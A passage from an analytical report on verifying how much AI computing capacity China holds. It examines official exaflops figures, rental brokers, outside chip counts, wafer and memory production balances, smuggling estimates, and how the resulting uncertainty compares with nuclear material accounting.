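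Smaller brokers do similar work. INESA, a state-owned company in Shanghai, offered customers more than 18 exaflops from 15 providers, according to *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2025). Pengcheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, has linked computing nodes from more than 20 cities.

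### Who bought the chips and who uses them

Suppose a company owned by a city in Inner Mongolia buys 10,000 chips, a state telecom operator runs them, and a broker in Shanghai finds the customers. In one month a hospital, a carmaker and a military research institute each rent some of the chips. The purchase record lists only the city's company, so it would be the same if the military institute had rented all 10,000.

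This makes the basic reconciliation calculation harder. Because the owner's chips run customers' work, a verifier would need a declaration from every customer at the site to compare chip-hours with declared work. A ministry that rented 1,000 chips at each of ten sites would have a 10,000-chip project without buying any, and at a site with 10,000 chips it would account for only a tenth of the chip-hours. Training one large model across ten cities is difficult because the chips have to keep exchanging results, but inference and smaller experiments are much easier to divide.

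Ordinary cloud rental has the same effect, as when American intelligence agencies rent from Amazon. The Chinese network adds more intermediaries, each holding part of the record. Central scheduling could help a verifier, since the scheduler has to track who sent each job and where it ran. One complete log would be more useful than thousands of separate rental contracts, provided the verifier could see and test it.

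Such a log would so far have covered only a small share of the network. At the end of 2025, a national trial platform monitored 1,129 computing facilities but could schedule work on only 110,000 petaflops, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That was 7% of the national total at the time. The CGTN report says that 1.37 million petaflops, about 72% of the total, were "connected" to a monitoring and dispatch platform in March 2026. A connected site may only report its status, in which case the records of who used its chips presumably stay with its operator.

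### What the ministry's figure measures

MIIT announced the 1,882 exaflops at a press conference on 21 April 2026. A report by the World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based organisation, labels the figure "FP16", meaning 16-bit arithmetic. A summary from the ministry's WeChat account, carried by Huanqiu (2026), uses the same label. Neither text specifies whether the figure is based on dense or sparse ratings.

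An H100 performs 0.989 petaflops of dense 16-bit arithmetic, so on that reading the total is 1,882,000 ÷ 0.989, or about 1.90 million H100e. If the ministry added up sparse ratings, or used dense 8-bit ratings and labelled them wrongly, the total is half as large, about 0.95 million. The ministry may also have mixed different kinds of ratings, because suppliers advertise their chips in different ways.

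The 2021 white paper explains how CAICT calculated an earlier total:

AI computing capacity = sum over the last six years of (AI chips shipped that year × average speed of those chips)

This method counts shipments to China and assumes that every chip works for six years. It therefore includes chips in warehouses and probably misses smuggled ones. The ministry may since have switched to reports from the sites. These could cover smuggled chips, but a site could also exaggerate or report equipment that it had only ordered.

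The older method may be unreliable. It gave China 52% of the world's AI computing in 2020 and the United States 19%, although American companies already ran the largest clouds. Chinese officials now rank their country second.

The unit has also changed. The white paper converted all capacity to its 32-bit equivalent, and an H100 is between 2 and 15 times faster at 16 bits than at 32, depending on which of its circuits do the 32-bit work. The 2023 plan set a target of 300 exaflops in total by 2025, 35% of it (105 exaflops) for AI. The ministry's figure for AI at the end of 2025 was 1,590 exaflops, 15 times the target. Much of the difference may be real growth, but the plan repeats the white paper's rule that one exaflops equals five Tianhe-2A supercomputers, which suggests it still used 32-bit units. An analyst who joined the two series would attribute some of the increase to new data centres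 when it came from the change of unit.

The recent figures are at least consistent with each other. The National Bureau of Statistics (2026) carried a report of 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year. That implies 789 exaflops in June 2025, and *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (People's Daily) gives 788. China Daily (2026) gives the year-end figure, and UDN reports the latest figure with a growth rate that implies the September 2025 total.

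| End of | Reported exaflops | Increase over three months | H100e if dense 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | – | 0.80 million |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 (implied) | 266 | 1.07 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 536 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 292 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 303 | 2.21 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 407 | 2.62 million |

Published capacity grew about twice as much in the last quarter of 2025 as in the quarter before or the quarter after. Many sites may have opened before the end of the year, or the ministry may have started counting sites that already existed. In April 2026 a vice-minister promised to "promote the full coverage of automatic monitoring", according to GMT8 Press' *Support the advance research of space computing power technology* (2026), so coverage was presumably still incomplete.

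The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, reported more than 2,450 exaflops for the end of July 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году*. If the ministry's figure rose evenly between June and September, it would have been about 2,320 exaflops at that point. The difference of 130 exaflops equals about 130,000 H100e and could reflect unusually fast growth in July or a different way of counting.

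### An outside count of about the same size

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, is the most useful outside comparison. It adds up legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production, and estimates that there are about 1.82 million H100e inside China. Its headline estimate of 2.8 million also includes about a million that Chinese users rent abroad. The ministry's figure for March, read as dense 16-bit arithmetic, is only 5% higher than the 1.82 million estimate.

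The match suggests that the total is the right order of magnitude. It would be surprising if China had only 200,000 H100e, or as many as 20 million. But the match cannot confirm the total to within 5%, because the count is far less certain than that. The low ends of ChinaTalk's three ranges add up to 1.15 million H100e and the high ends to 3.02 million, although all three are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. The count also does not subtract failed chips, and some of its shipment figures stop in June 2025.

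ChinaTalk uses 8-bit speeds, while the ministry uses 16-bit speeds. NVIDIA's A100, H800 and H20 are worth the same number of H100e on either scale because they, like the H100, run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The difference could matter for the domestic chips, which make up about half of the count. In the extreme case where none of them ran any faster at 8 bits, they would be worth twice as many H100e on the ministry's scale.

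The table subtracts the ministry's figure from ChinaTalk's under four assumptions. A positive difference would mean that some chips in China were not counted in the official total.

| Assumption | Ministry (thousand H100e) | ChinaTalk (thousand H100e) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit, all chips included | 1,903 | 1,816 | −87 |
| Same, but the ministry leaves out smuggled chips | 1,903 | 1,364 | −539 |
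| The ministry used sparse ratings | 951 | 1,816 | +865 |
| Domestic chips no faster at 8 bits than at 16 | 1,903 | 2,720 | +817 |

Depending on whether the ministry used dense or sparse ratings, there is therefore either no unexplained compute or enough for 173 clusters of 5,000 H100e each. The ministry could resolve this by stating which rating it used. Even then, a 1% error in the total would be about 19,000 H100e, several times the size of a cluster that would worry a verifier.

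The growth rates agree less well than the totals. Between June 2025 and March 2026 the official figure rose by 1,094 exaflops, or 1.1 million H100e. In ChinaTalk's count, all domestic chips plus all chips smuggled during 2025 come to about 1.2 million H100e. Nine-tenths of these would have had to enter service in those nine months to produce the official increase. Operators may have stored chips and then installed them all at once, but late reporting by older sites or an undercount by ChinaTalk seems at least as likely. The two totals may have been growing at different rates and happened to match in the spring of 2026.

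It is also unclear how independent the two estimates are. If the ministry still adds up shipments, both could rely on the same company reports and repeat the same mistakes. The same doubt applies to a forecast published by the American research firm IDC with Inspur, a Chinese server maker. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that they forecast 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026. The 87.9% growth rate implies about 1,370 exaflops for 2025, about 14% below the ministry's figure.

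### The Top500 comparison

The 1,882 exaflops drew attention abroad partly because of a comparison with China's machines on the Top500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, a reprint from the South China Morning Post, made the comparison. The article warns that the two are not directly comparable, but its headline suggests a vast hidden reserve.

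The Top500 ranks machines by how fast they solve a very large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic, the precision that physicists and engineers often need. The machines' owners run the test and submit the results voluntarily. The ministry's figure covers AI chips nationwide at 16-bit precision, and if it follows the white paper's method, it uses rated speeds, which no machine quite reaches in practice.

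The factor of 6,000 implies that China's listed machines total about 0.3 exaflops. The Star estimates that adjusting for the number format would reduce the ministry's total to between 120 and 230 exaflops. That is still roughly 400 to 700 times the listed figure, presumably mostly because the ministry's total covers every AI chip in the country, while the list covers a small number of supercomputers. Even the adjusted total is probably too high, because NVIDIA's H20, the chip China bought the most of in ChinaTalk's count, is nearly 150 times slower at 64 bits than at 16.

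The same arithmetic would imply a "dark pool" inside a single American machine with no hidden hardware. Summit, the former Oak Ridge supercomputer, scored 0.149 exaflops on the Top500. Its 27,648 NVIDIA chips each had a 16-bit peak of 125 trillion operations a second, for a total of 3.5 exaflops, or 23 times its score.

China's withdrawal from the list still made verification harder. Jack Dongarra, who helped found the Top500, told the South China Morning Post in 2023 that China had stopped submitting its most advanced machines as export controls and tensions with the United States increased. He thought it likely that the country was still building some of the world's fastest. An entry normally gives the site, manufacturer, processor type and measured speed, and often the power draw. An owner cannot obtain a score for a machine that does not exist, so each entry gave some protection against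 exaggeration. The white paper relied on the Top500 and a similar Chinese list for its estimate of supercomputing.

The loss was smaller for AI, because companies had no obligation to enter their AI clusters and a military that wanted to hide a machine would not have submitted it. The list was most useful for showing what Chinese engineers could build, which helps an analyst judge whether a claimed site is plausible.

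### What a national total leaves out

The ministry gives no figure for military use. The 2023 plan discusses applications in industry, education, finance, transport, healthcare and energy, but not defence. If a military institute rents chips from a commercial site, the official total already includes them, so comparing totals could not reveal the military use. If the ministry adds up shipments, it may also count chips on a military base without knowing where they went, but a total based on site reports would probably omit them. A verifier would need to know which method the ministry uses before deciding whether a gap between the official total and an outside count has anything to do with the military.

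Pooling also makes it easy to count the same chips twice. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Overview*, the city had 70 exaflops of its own computing capacity, while a regional project had "mobilized" more than 900 exaflops from Beijing, its neighbours and western China. The larger figure is nearly half of the national total for March 2026. If a western city reported its chips and Beijing reported access to the same ones, a careless analyst could count both. The capacities that national platforms have "connected", "gathered" or made "schedulable" may overlap in the same way, so adding them together would be a mistake.

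Counting planned capacity as operating capacity can cause especially large errors at very large sites. Global Times reports that the private company Envision opened an AI campus at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, in August 2026 with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. At 1.5 kW per chip, that would power about 1.3 million H100s. A campus can open with only its first building in use, and counting all the planned capacity as operating would increase the March total by about 70%. Local officials have some incentive to report high figures, since the 2023 plan set yearly targets for computing capacity.

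Other sites exist but are little used. In 2023 the ministry wanted closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where operators had filled less than half of their racks. ServerNews reports that data centres in the East Data, West Compute programme are still idle and that operators struggle to sell their capacity. Idle chips count towards total capacity, but an operator could hide a secret project by recording the machines it uses as unsold. If a third of 1.9 million H100e were idle, about 5.5 billion chip-hours would go unused each year. A secret project that used 5,000 of those chips all year would need 44 million chip-hours, less than 1% of the idle total.

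### Checking one site at a time

A verifier could avoid some of these problems by checking individual sites and comparing them with the total. One candidate is a network node in Zhengzhou, Henan province, which reportedly has 60,000 accelerator cards. That number is unconfirmed, and the site's capacity also depends on which chips the cards use. ChinaTalk's conversions put 60,000 H20s at about 9,000 H100e and 60,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips at about 46,000. Even the higher figure is only 2.4% of the March total, so confirming every card at Zhengzhou would reveal almost nothing about the rest of the network.

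Official figures exist for some other places. Beijing's AI Public Computing Platform passed 10,000 petaflops in March 2025, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025). If that refers to dense 16-bit arithmetic, it is about 10,000 H100e. An inspector given the model and number of the chips could check the figure in an afternoon. Lian gives a citywide total for Hohhot of more than 125,000 petaflops, 96% of it for AI. The AI portion is about 120 exaflops, or 6% of the national total for March.

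Adding up every city's capacity in this way would test the national figure of 1,882 exaflops. If the total were much higher, some of the cities' capacity must have been exaggerated or counted twice. If it were much lower, the verifier could ask where the rest was. The cities' figures would have to use the same date and numerical precision, and treat shared capacity in the same way. The verifier would also need to visit a sample of the sites, because a government could produce false city figures that add up to the national one.

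The US Department of Energy publishes much of this information for its supercomputers. An outsider could look up the number and type of chips in Summit, calculate its peak speed, compare that with the measured score, and remove the machine from the stock after Oak Ridge retired it in 2024. The department is almost as open about El Capitan, a machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that simulates nuclear weapons. Its count of more than 43,000 AMD processors and its Top500 score of about 1.8 exaflops are public, although much of its work is secret. A state can therefore declare the hardware at a sensitive site without describing the calculations.

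This openness does not extend to American compute as a whole. The United States publishes no national total, as The Star points out, mainly because private companies own most of the hardware. The intelligence agencies' classified clouds do not appear on the Top500 either.

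## Counting chips from the factory when there are no sales records

A government can leave a computing site out of its published figures, but the chips at that site still came from a factory. A production balance therefore adds the chips a country makes to those it imports, legally or otherwise, and subtracts those it exports, scraps or keeps at known sites. Any chips left over are in a warehouse or at an undeclared site, unless one of the other numbers is wrong.

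NVIDIA's published revenue makes it fairly easy to count American chips. China's chip industry publishes far less, so the analyst has to estimate how many chips a factory makes from what goes into it.

### From wafers to finished chips

Chip factories print circuits on wafers, which are discs of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. Each wafer holds many copies of the same rectangular circuit, called dies, which a machine saws apart. The yield is the share of dies that work. A packaging plant then mounts one or more working dies on a base with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that supply the processor with data. Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, uses two dies in its Ascend 910C.

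The number of chips that the dies allow is:

chips = wafers started × candidate dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

A common approximation for the number of candidate dies on a wafer is πd²/4S − πd/√(2S), where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of each die. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 80 candidate dies of 665 square millimetres.

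Suppose a factory starts 20,000 wafers with 80 candidate dies each, and each chip uses two dies. The last column uses ChinaTalk's conversion for the 910C, about 0.77 H100e per chip.

| Yield | Working dies | Two-die chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 480,000 | 240,000 | 184,000 |
| 40% | 640,000 | 320,000 | 246,000 |
| 50% | 800,000 | 400,000 | 307,000 |

An error of ten percentage points in the yield raises or lowers the estimated count by 80,000 chips, or about 61,000 H100e. That is enough for 12 clusters of 5,000 H100e each.

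Memory sets a separate limit. The 910C needs about eight stacks of HBM, so a country with 2 million stacks can finish only 250,000 chips, however many dies it has. In the example, the factory would finish 250,000 chips at either 40% or 50% yield, and the surplus dies would go into storage. When memory is the scarcer input, an analyst who can count the stacks does not need a precise yield estimate. Packaging failures also waste some good parts. If one package in ten fails, assembling 320,000 chips produces only 288,000 working ones.

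The year's output then joins the existing stock:

closing stock = opening stock + chips made + legal imports + smuggled chips − exports − retirements

ChinaTalk leaves out chip retirements, which could be substantial. If 5% of the 1.82 million H100e that it places inside China failed in a year, that would remove 91,000 H100e. A government could also hide working chips by reporting them as burnt out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, which would stop owners from repairing them for use elsewhere. This would not help if the certifying government was itself hiding the chips.

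### What outsiders can observe

Factory equipment is well documented because China still buys much of it abroad. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking machines in 2024, up from almost none in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Foreign toolmakers report their sales by region, and several key suppliers earn well over 40% of their revenue in China. An analyst can use those figures to estimate how many wafers Chinese factories could process.

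The estimate is still imprecise. Chinese companies stockpile machines before new export controls take effect, so a machine that arrived in 2024 may have sat unused until 2026. Some machines come through third countries, and Huawei has created a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign designs. Patel and colleagues also describe a growing network of shell companies around Huawei's own factories.

Published figures for China's advanced capacity therefore differ. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, to reach 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report from July 2026, puts Chinese chipmakers at about 30,000 a month in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes a plan for a five-fold increase to 100,000, which implies a starting point of 20,000.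 The three may define "advanced" differently, but an analyst choosing among them could be wrong by a factor of two even before estimating yield.

Imported memory is easier to count. Patel and colleagues calculate that China obtained 13 million stacks of HBM from abroad, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung alone supplied 11.4 million. About 7 million of those arrived in the month between Washington's announcement of new controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline. Samsung, a Korean company, has no obvious interest in hiding Huawei's production, so its sales are the kind of independent evidence that reconciliation needs. But some memory later reached China attached to non-functional chips, and an analyst counting HBM shipments would have missed it.

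This evidence will become less useful as China makes more of its own memory. The main Chinese producer, CXMT, had capacity for about 250,000 wafers a month in 2025, nearly all of it for ordinary memory. Outsiders can estimate the size of its factories, but CXMT decides internally what share of its wafers to turn into HBM.

An analyst can find the size of a die by buying a chip and taking it apart, but yield, the share of dies that work, is much harder to learn. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite reports that SMIC's yield was below 50% on the 7-nanometre process it uses for AI chips, against 90% at TSMC. They note that yield also depends on the chip's design. In the simplest model, yield equals e^(−DS), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and S is the area of the die. Under this model, a process that yields 40% on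 665-square-millimetre dies would yield 87% on 100-square-millimetre dies. If an analyst heard that SMIC's yield was 87%, without knowing that the figure was for a small phone processor, their estimate of the number of AI chips would be more than double what it should be.

The most troublesome unknown for a verifier looking for military compute is how SMIC divides its wafers between AI chips and phone processors, which use the same kind of capacity. At 45,000 wafers a month, SMIC could process 540,000 a year. With the illustrative 80 dies per wafer and 40% yield, each 1% of those wafers would make about 86,000 two-die chips, or 66,000 H100e. If enough memory were available, moving 1.5% of the wafers from phones to AI chips for one year would supply a military cluster of 100,000 H100e. No foreign toolmaker or memory supplier would notice a change that small.

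### How many chips Huawei makes

The published estimates cover a wide range, partly because they mix reported output with targets and forecasts.

| Year | Source | Huawei AI chips | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Blablová and Rahman | 200,000 | Reported output, one model only |
| 2024 | Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | Estimated shipments |
| 2025 | Blablová and Rahman | 400,000 | Reported target |
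| 2025 | UDN | about 750,000 | Implied by the 2026 figure |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Forecast made in September 2025 |
| 2026 | Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 | Forecast with Chinese memory only |
| 2026 | UDN | 1.5 million | Expected shipments |

Specialists' estimates were far apart. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, used 800,000 chips in 2025 as a "very aggressive" assumption, double the highest public estimate the Council knew of. Patel and colleagues gave almost the same number as their ordinary forecast.

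Much of the disagreement concerns dies that Huawei got from TSMC rather than SMIC. US export controls bar TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, but shell companies ordered them on its behalf. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate of more than 2 million dies, while Patel and colleagues estimate more than 2.9 million. The extra 900,000 dies would be enough for 450,000 910Cs, or about 345,000 H100e. The dies were discovered after engineers took apart an Ascend chip and matched it to a design that TSMC had officially made for another Chinese firm, Sophgo. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter and says it followed the rules.

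The stockpile makes it hard to assign chips to the right year. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to have enough dies in 2025 for between 1.2 million and 1.5 million chips, but to finish only 805,000 because of the memory shortage. That would leave dies for roughly 370,000 to 700,000 chips. Huawei could package them later, and an analyst watching wafer production would see nothing unusual. Official plans can also combine old and new dies. According to Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance*, Huawei's plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026 included dies already in stock. Adding the old stockpile to that figure would count some dies twice.

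The forecasts for 2026 differ by a factor of at least five. Patel and colleagues reasoned that Huawei would exhaust its foreign HBM and have to rely on about 2 million stacks from CXMT. They knew that Huawei could use slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading language models. The later report of 1.5 million chips suggests that Huawei found more memory, accepted slower types or set a target that it may miss. Epoch AI considers memory the main limit on Huawei, even after allowing for stockpiles, smuggled HBM and lower-bandwidth substitutes. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026. That finding is important for export policy but offers little reassurance to a verifier looking for one cluster, since a small fraction of NVIDIA's output is still hundreds of thousands of chips.

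Revenue can be used as a rough check on the chip count. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI processors in 2025. Spread over 805,000 chips, that is about $9,300 each, less than the price of around $16,000 that Blablová and Rahman give for the older and weaker 910B. Huawei may have kept some chips for its own cloud or supplied some to the state below the market price, or the count may be too high. It is at least as likely that Huawei's chips sell for less than $16,000, because the same calculation for 2026, with $12 billion and 1.5 million chips, gives $8,000.

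None of these estimates identifies military buyers. Tom's Hardware names Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent among the companies that have placed orders, and Epoch AI assigns every Ascend chip to "Chinese customers" as a group. The estimates would be the same if the People's Liberation Army had received 50,000 Ascend chips.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are hard to count because everyone involved is trying to hide them. The American security think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended the work to the end of 2025 and estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

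Epoch AI estimated that number in two ways. The first used indictments and press investigations from outside China, which describe nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI reduced this total to allow for false or overstated allegations, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered cases. It assumed that between 10% and 80% of diversion is detected, with 25% as the central value. The lowest detection rate implies eight times as much smuggling as the highest. The median result was 530,000 H100e.

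The second method starts with the grey market inside China. The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors, many of them selling dozens of chips a month, and several sellers had told the New York Times of deals for hundreds or thousands of chips. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely volume of each and added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports, reaching an estimate of 700,000 H100e.

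Two methods that give similar answers are better evidence than one. Epoch AI averaged the two results to get its final estimate, and averaging narrowed the range. But both methods use several of the same cases, and other reports may also describe the same chips, so the errors are probably less independent than the narrower range suggests.

A single court case can change these estimates considerably. When American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of NVIDIA hardware, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. The increase reflected better information about chips that had already moved. ChinaTalk's total for 2024 and 2025 is 452,000 H100e, about 208,000 below Epoch AI's. Epoch AI attributes much of the gap to its assumption that more of the smuggled chips were new and powerful.

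Trade records provide some evidence that does not depend on finding a smuggler. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference had all been spent on Blackwell racks at HSBC's price of $42,000 per GPU, it would have bought about 76,000 GPUs. The true number of GPUs could be far smaller, because the category includes ordinary servers and countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. Oddly, the larger figure is China's, and a government that wanted to conceal the trade could stop publishing it.

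The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is an example of a production balance on a small scale. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, but NVIDIA counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 may have gone to China, although nobody has proved it. This comparison was possible because there were import records outside Megaspeed's control and NVIDIA could count the hardware.

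Less is known about who receives the chips. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Such purchases can leave records inside China, but 56 chips are less than 0.01% of Epoch AI's estimate.

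### ChinaTalk's two counts

ChinaTalk's April 2026 count is the most complete public attempt at the whole balance. Its total is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | Range | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 175,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 1,151,000 |
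| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 540,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 1,200,000 |

The precision of each row depends on who keeps the records. Legal imports have the narrowest range because NVIDIA and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Domestic chips come next, as some of their makers publish shipments, but ChinaTalk left out at least two small manufacturers because it couldn't find specifications for their chips. The figures for smuggled and rented compute come from simulations that combine scattered reports with assumptions about what those reports missed.

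A ChinaTalk colleague worked in the opposite direction, starting from the computing that China's AI services need. He estimated that chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and similar uses would keep 237,000 H100e running continuously. Inference chips are busy perhaps 55% of the time, so the services would need 431,000. He added 128,000 for training, which brought the minimum to about 558,000. He assumed that only 20% of the chips China had bought were in use at a given moment, and divided by that share to get 2.8 million.

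The two analysts compared results only after finishing, so neither copied the other. Their agreement is still weak confirmation, because the 20% figure came from conversations and common industry estimates. Using 30% instead lowers the total to 1.9 million, and using 10% raises it to 5.6 million.

The calculation may also count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips waiting for the next run. If 20% is the share of chips running at any moment, the calculation should divide only the number running by 20%. That number is about 270,000 when training is averaged over the year, so the total would be about 1.4 million, half the published figure.

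Even a sound demand estimate could easily miss a secret cluster. The analyst allowed 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military-related work, industrial systems and anything else he had missed, and said he was least confident in that number. He also assumed that five of the organisations training models were state or military-related, but noted that military use of AI leaves almost no public trace. The method treats 80% of the fleet, or 2.2 million H100e, as idle, in transit or in reserve, so a hidden project could be using 100,000 of them without creating any discrepancy.

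### The smallest cluster a balance can reveal

ChinaTalk's 90% range is 3 million H100e wide. A military cluster of 100,000 H100e would be among the larger AI systems in the world, but it is only one thirtieth of that width. Even the range for legal imports, the best-documented part of the count, is wider than 100,000 H100e.

If the errors follow a bell curve, the width of a 90% range is about the size of the smallest hidden stock that the balance can reliably detect. Suppose a verifier raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a set level, and wants only a 5% chance of a false alarm. That level must be 1.645 standard errors above zero. For a 95% chance of detection, a hidden stock must be another 1.645 standard errors larger, or 3.29 in all, which is also the width of a 90% range. ChinaTalk's range is lopsided, so this is only approximate.

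A verifier looking for machines inside China can ignore compute rented abroad. If the other three errors are independent, they combine to a range about 1.3 million H100e wide, which is still 13 times the size of the 100,000 H100e cluster. Perfect knowledge of smuggling would narrow the range to about 570,000. To detect the cluster, the verifier would have to know the stock inside China to within about 3% either way. The verifier must also subtract the chips at known sites, which adds error. The verifier cannot use the ministry's capacity figure for this, because the choice between dense and sparse ratings alone changes it by half.

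Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adds a plant's receipts to its opening stock, subtracts shipments and the closing stock, and calls the difference "material unaccounted for". It is seldom zero, because some plutonium sticks to pipes or leaves in waste and every measurement has an error. A large plant that extracts plutonium from spent nuclear fuel might handle 8,000 kilograms of it a year. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, but with a standard error of 1%, or 80 kilograms, the balance could not reliably detect a loss smaller than 263 kilograms.

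Japan's Tokai plant had such a residual. In 2003 officials acknowledged that its plutonium accounts were 206 kilograms short after 25 years, about 3% of what it had separated. They later attributed most of the shortfall to waste and radioactive decay, and the IAEA did not accuse Japan of diverting it. Inspectors at such plants also rely on cameras, seals and frequent visits, partly because accounts alone can't show whether missing plutonium was diverted.

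Chip accounting could in principle be more accurate than plutonium accounting. Plutonium in a processing plant is a liquid or a powder that inspectors have to weigh and sample, but finished chips are separate objects with serial numbers. A verifier with full access could count them, as the IAEA can count fuel rods that are already sealed into assemblies. ChinaTalk's wide range comes from a lack of access to factories, smugglers and cloud companies. More careful calculation from the same public sources would narrow it only a little.

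### Do secret programmes leave a trail?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that supply records offer some protection even against secret state projects, because classified programmes "will likely have sourced their chips through traceable channels" at some point. It rates supply-chain tracking as very useful for international verification of clusters as small as 16 H100e.

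The argument is strong for American agencies because they buy NVIDIA chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan and companies such as HPE or Dell build into servers. These chips contribute to NVIDIA's reported revenue even if the final contract is secret. But it may not be possible to trace them all the way to the agency. When Amazon buys chips for its classified cloud, the public estimates assign them to Amazon, just as they do with chips for commercial customers.

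Worldwide ownership data have the same limitation. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million units of AI compute to a named company. They call these units chips, but Epoch AI measures compute in H100 equivalents (H100e). Of the remainder, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners as a group and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify many of these owners, leaving around a million units unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper limit on how large a hidden cluster could be.

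The limit is less reliable when the suspect is a government. A secret cluster's chips could be among the 15.7 million units that already have an owner, if that owner is a cloud company with a classified customer. They could also be missing from the 20.2 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not count smuggled chips, and its Chinese category covers companies based in China, whether or not the state controls them. ChinaTalk also found about 204,000 H100e from nine smaller Chinese designers, which may explain most of the difference between Epoch AI's total and ChinaTalk's total for legal imports and domestic chips. Chips are also much harder to locate than to match to an owner. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that housed only about 15% of the world total.

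For Chinese chips, the strength of the argument depends on how much of each chip is foreign. A 910C with TSMC dies and Samsung memory left records in Taiwan and Korea, though the shell companies kept anyone from understanding them for some time. A chip with SMIC dies and CXMT memory leaves records only in China. Huawei is formally a private company, but SMIC depends on state support and the government increasingly directs the market. UDN reports that a Chinese vice-premier accused large AI users who refused domestic chips of being traitors. If the government wanted a military cluster, it could influence the designer, the factory and the buyer, and none of them would have a strong reason to contradict it. Imported chipmaking machines would still leave foreign records, but these show what a factory could make, not where its chips went.

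Under the proposed agreement, international inspectors would spot-check sales data. This works well against false entries. If 2% of the records were false and inspectors could recognise them, checking 149 records at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a chip that the factory never recorded as sold would not appear in any sample of sales records. To find it, inspectors would need the factory's production records and some way to check their accuracy.

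South Africa once provided records of that kind for its nuclear programme. It had secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The IAEA then had to judge whether the government had declared all its highly enriched uranium, most of which came from a plant that had operated since the 1970s. The inspectors' first calculations showed an apparent discrepancy. South Africa gave them the plant's old operating and accounting records and let them interview former staff and visit sites they asked to see. They used this evidence to work out what the plant could have produced, allowing for a long shutdown after an accident. In 1993 they concluded that the result was consistent with the declaration.

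A chip factory should have equally detailed records, since it tracks each batch of wafers and tests the dies before packaging. With those logs, the verifier in the earlier example could count the working dies instead of guessing the yield, and would no longer have to choose between 240,000 and 400,000 chips. But South Africa had already given up its weapons and wanted other countries to believe it. A government that was still hiding a cluster would have strong reason to withhold the logs or alter them before handing them over.

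## Finding data centres from satellite images and other outside evidence

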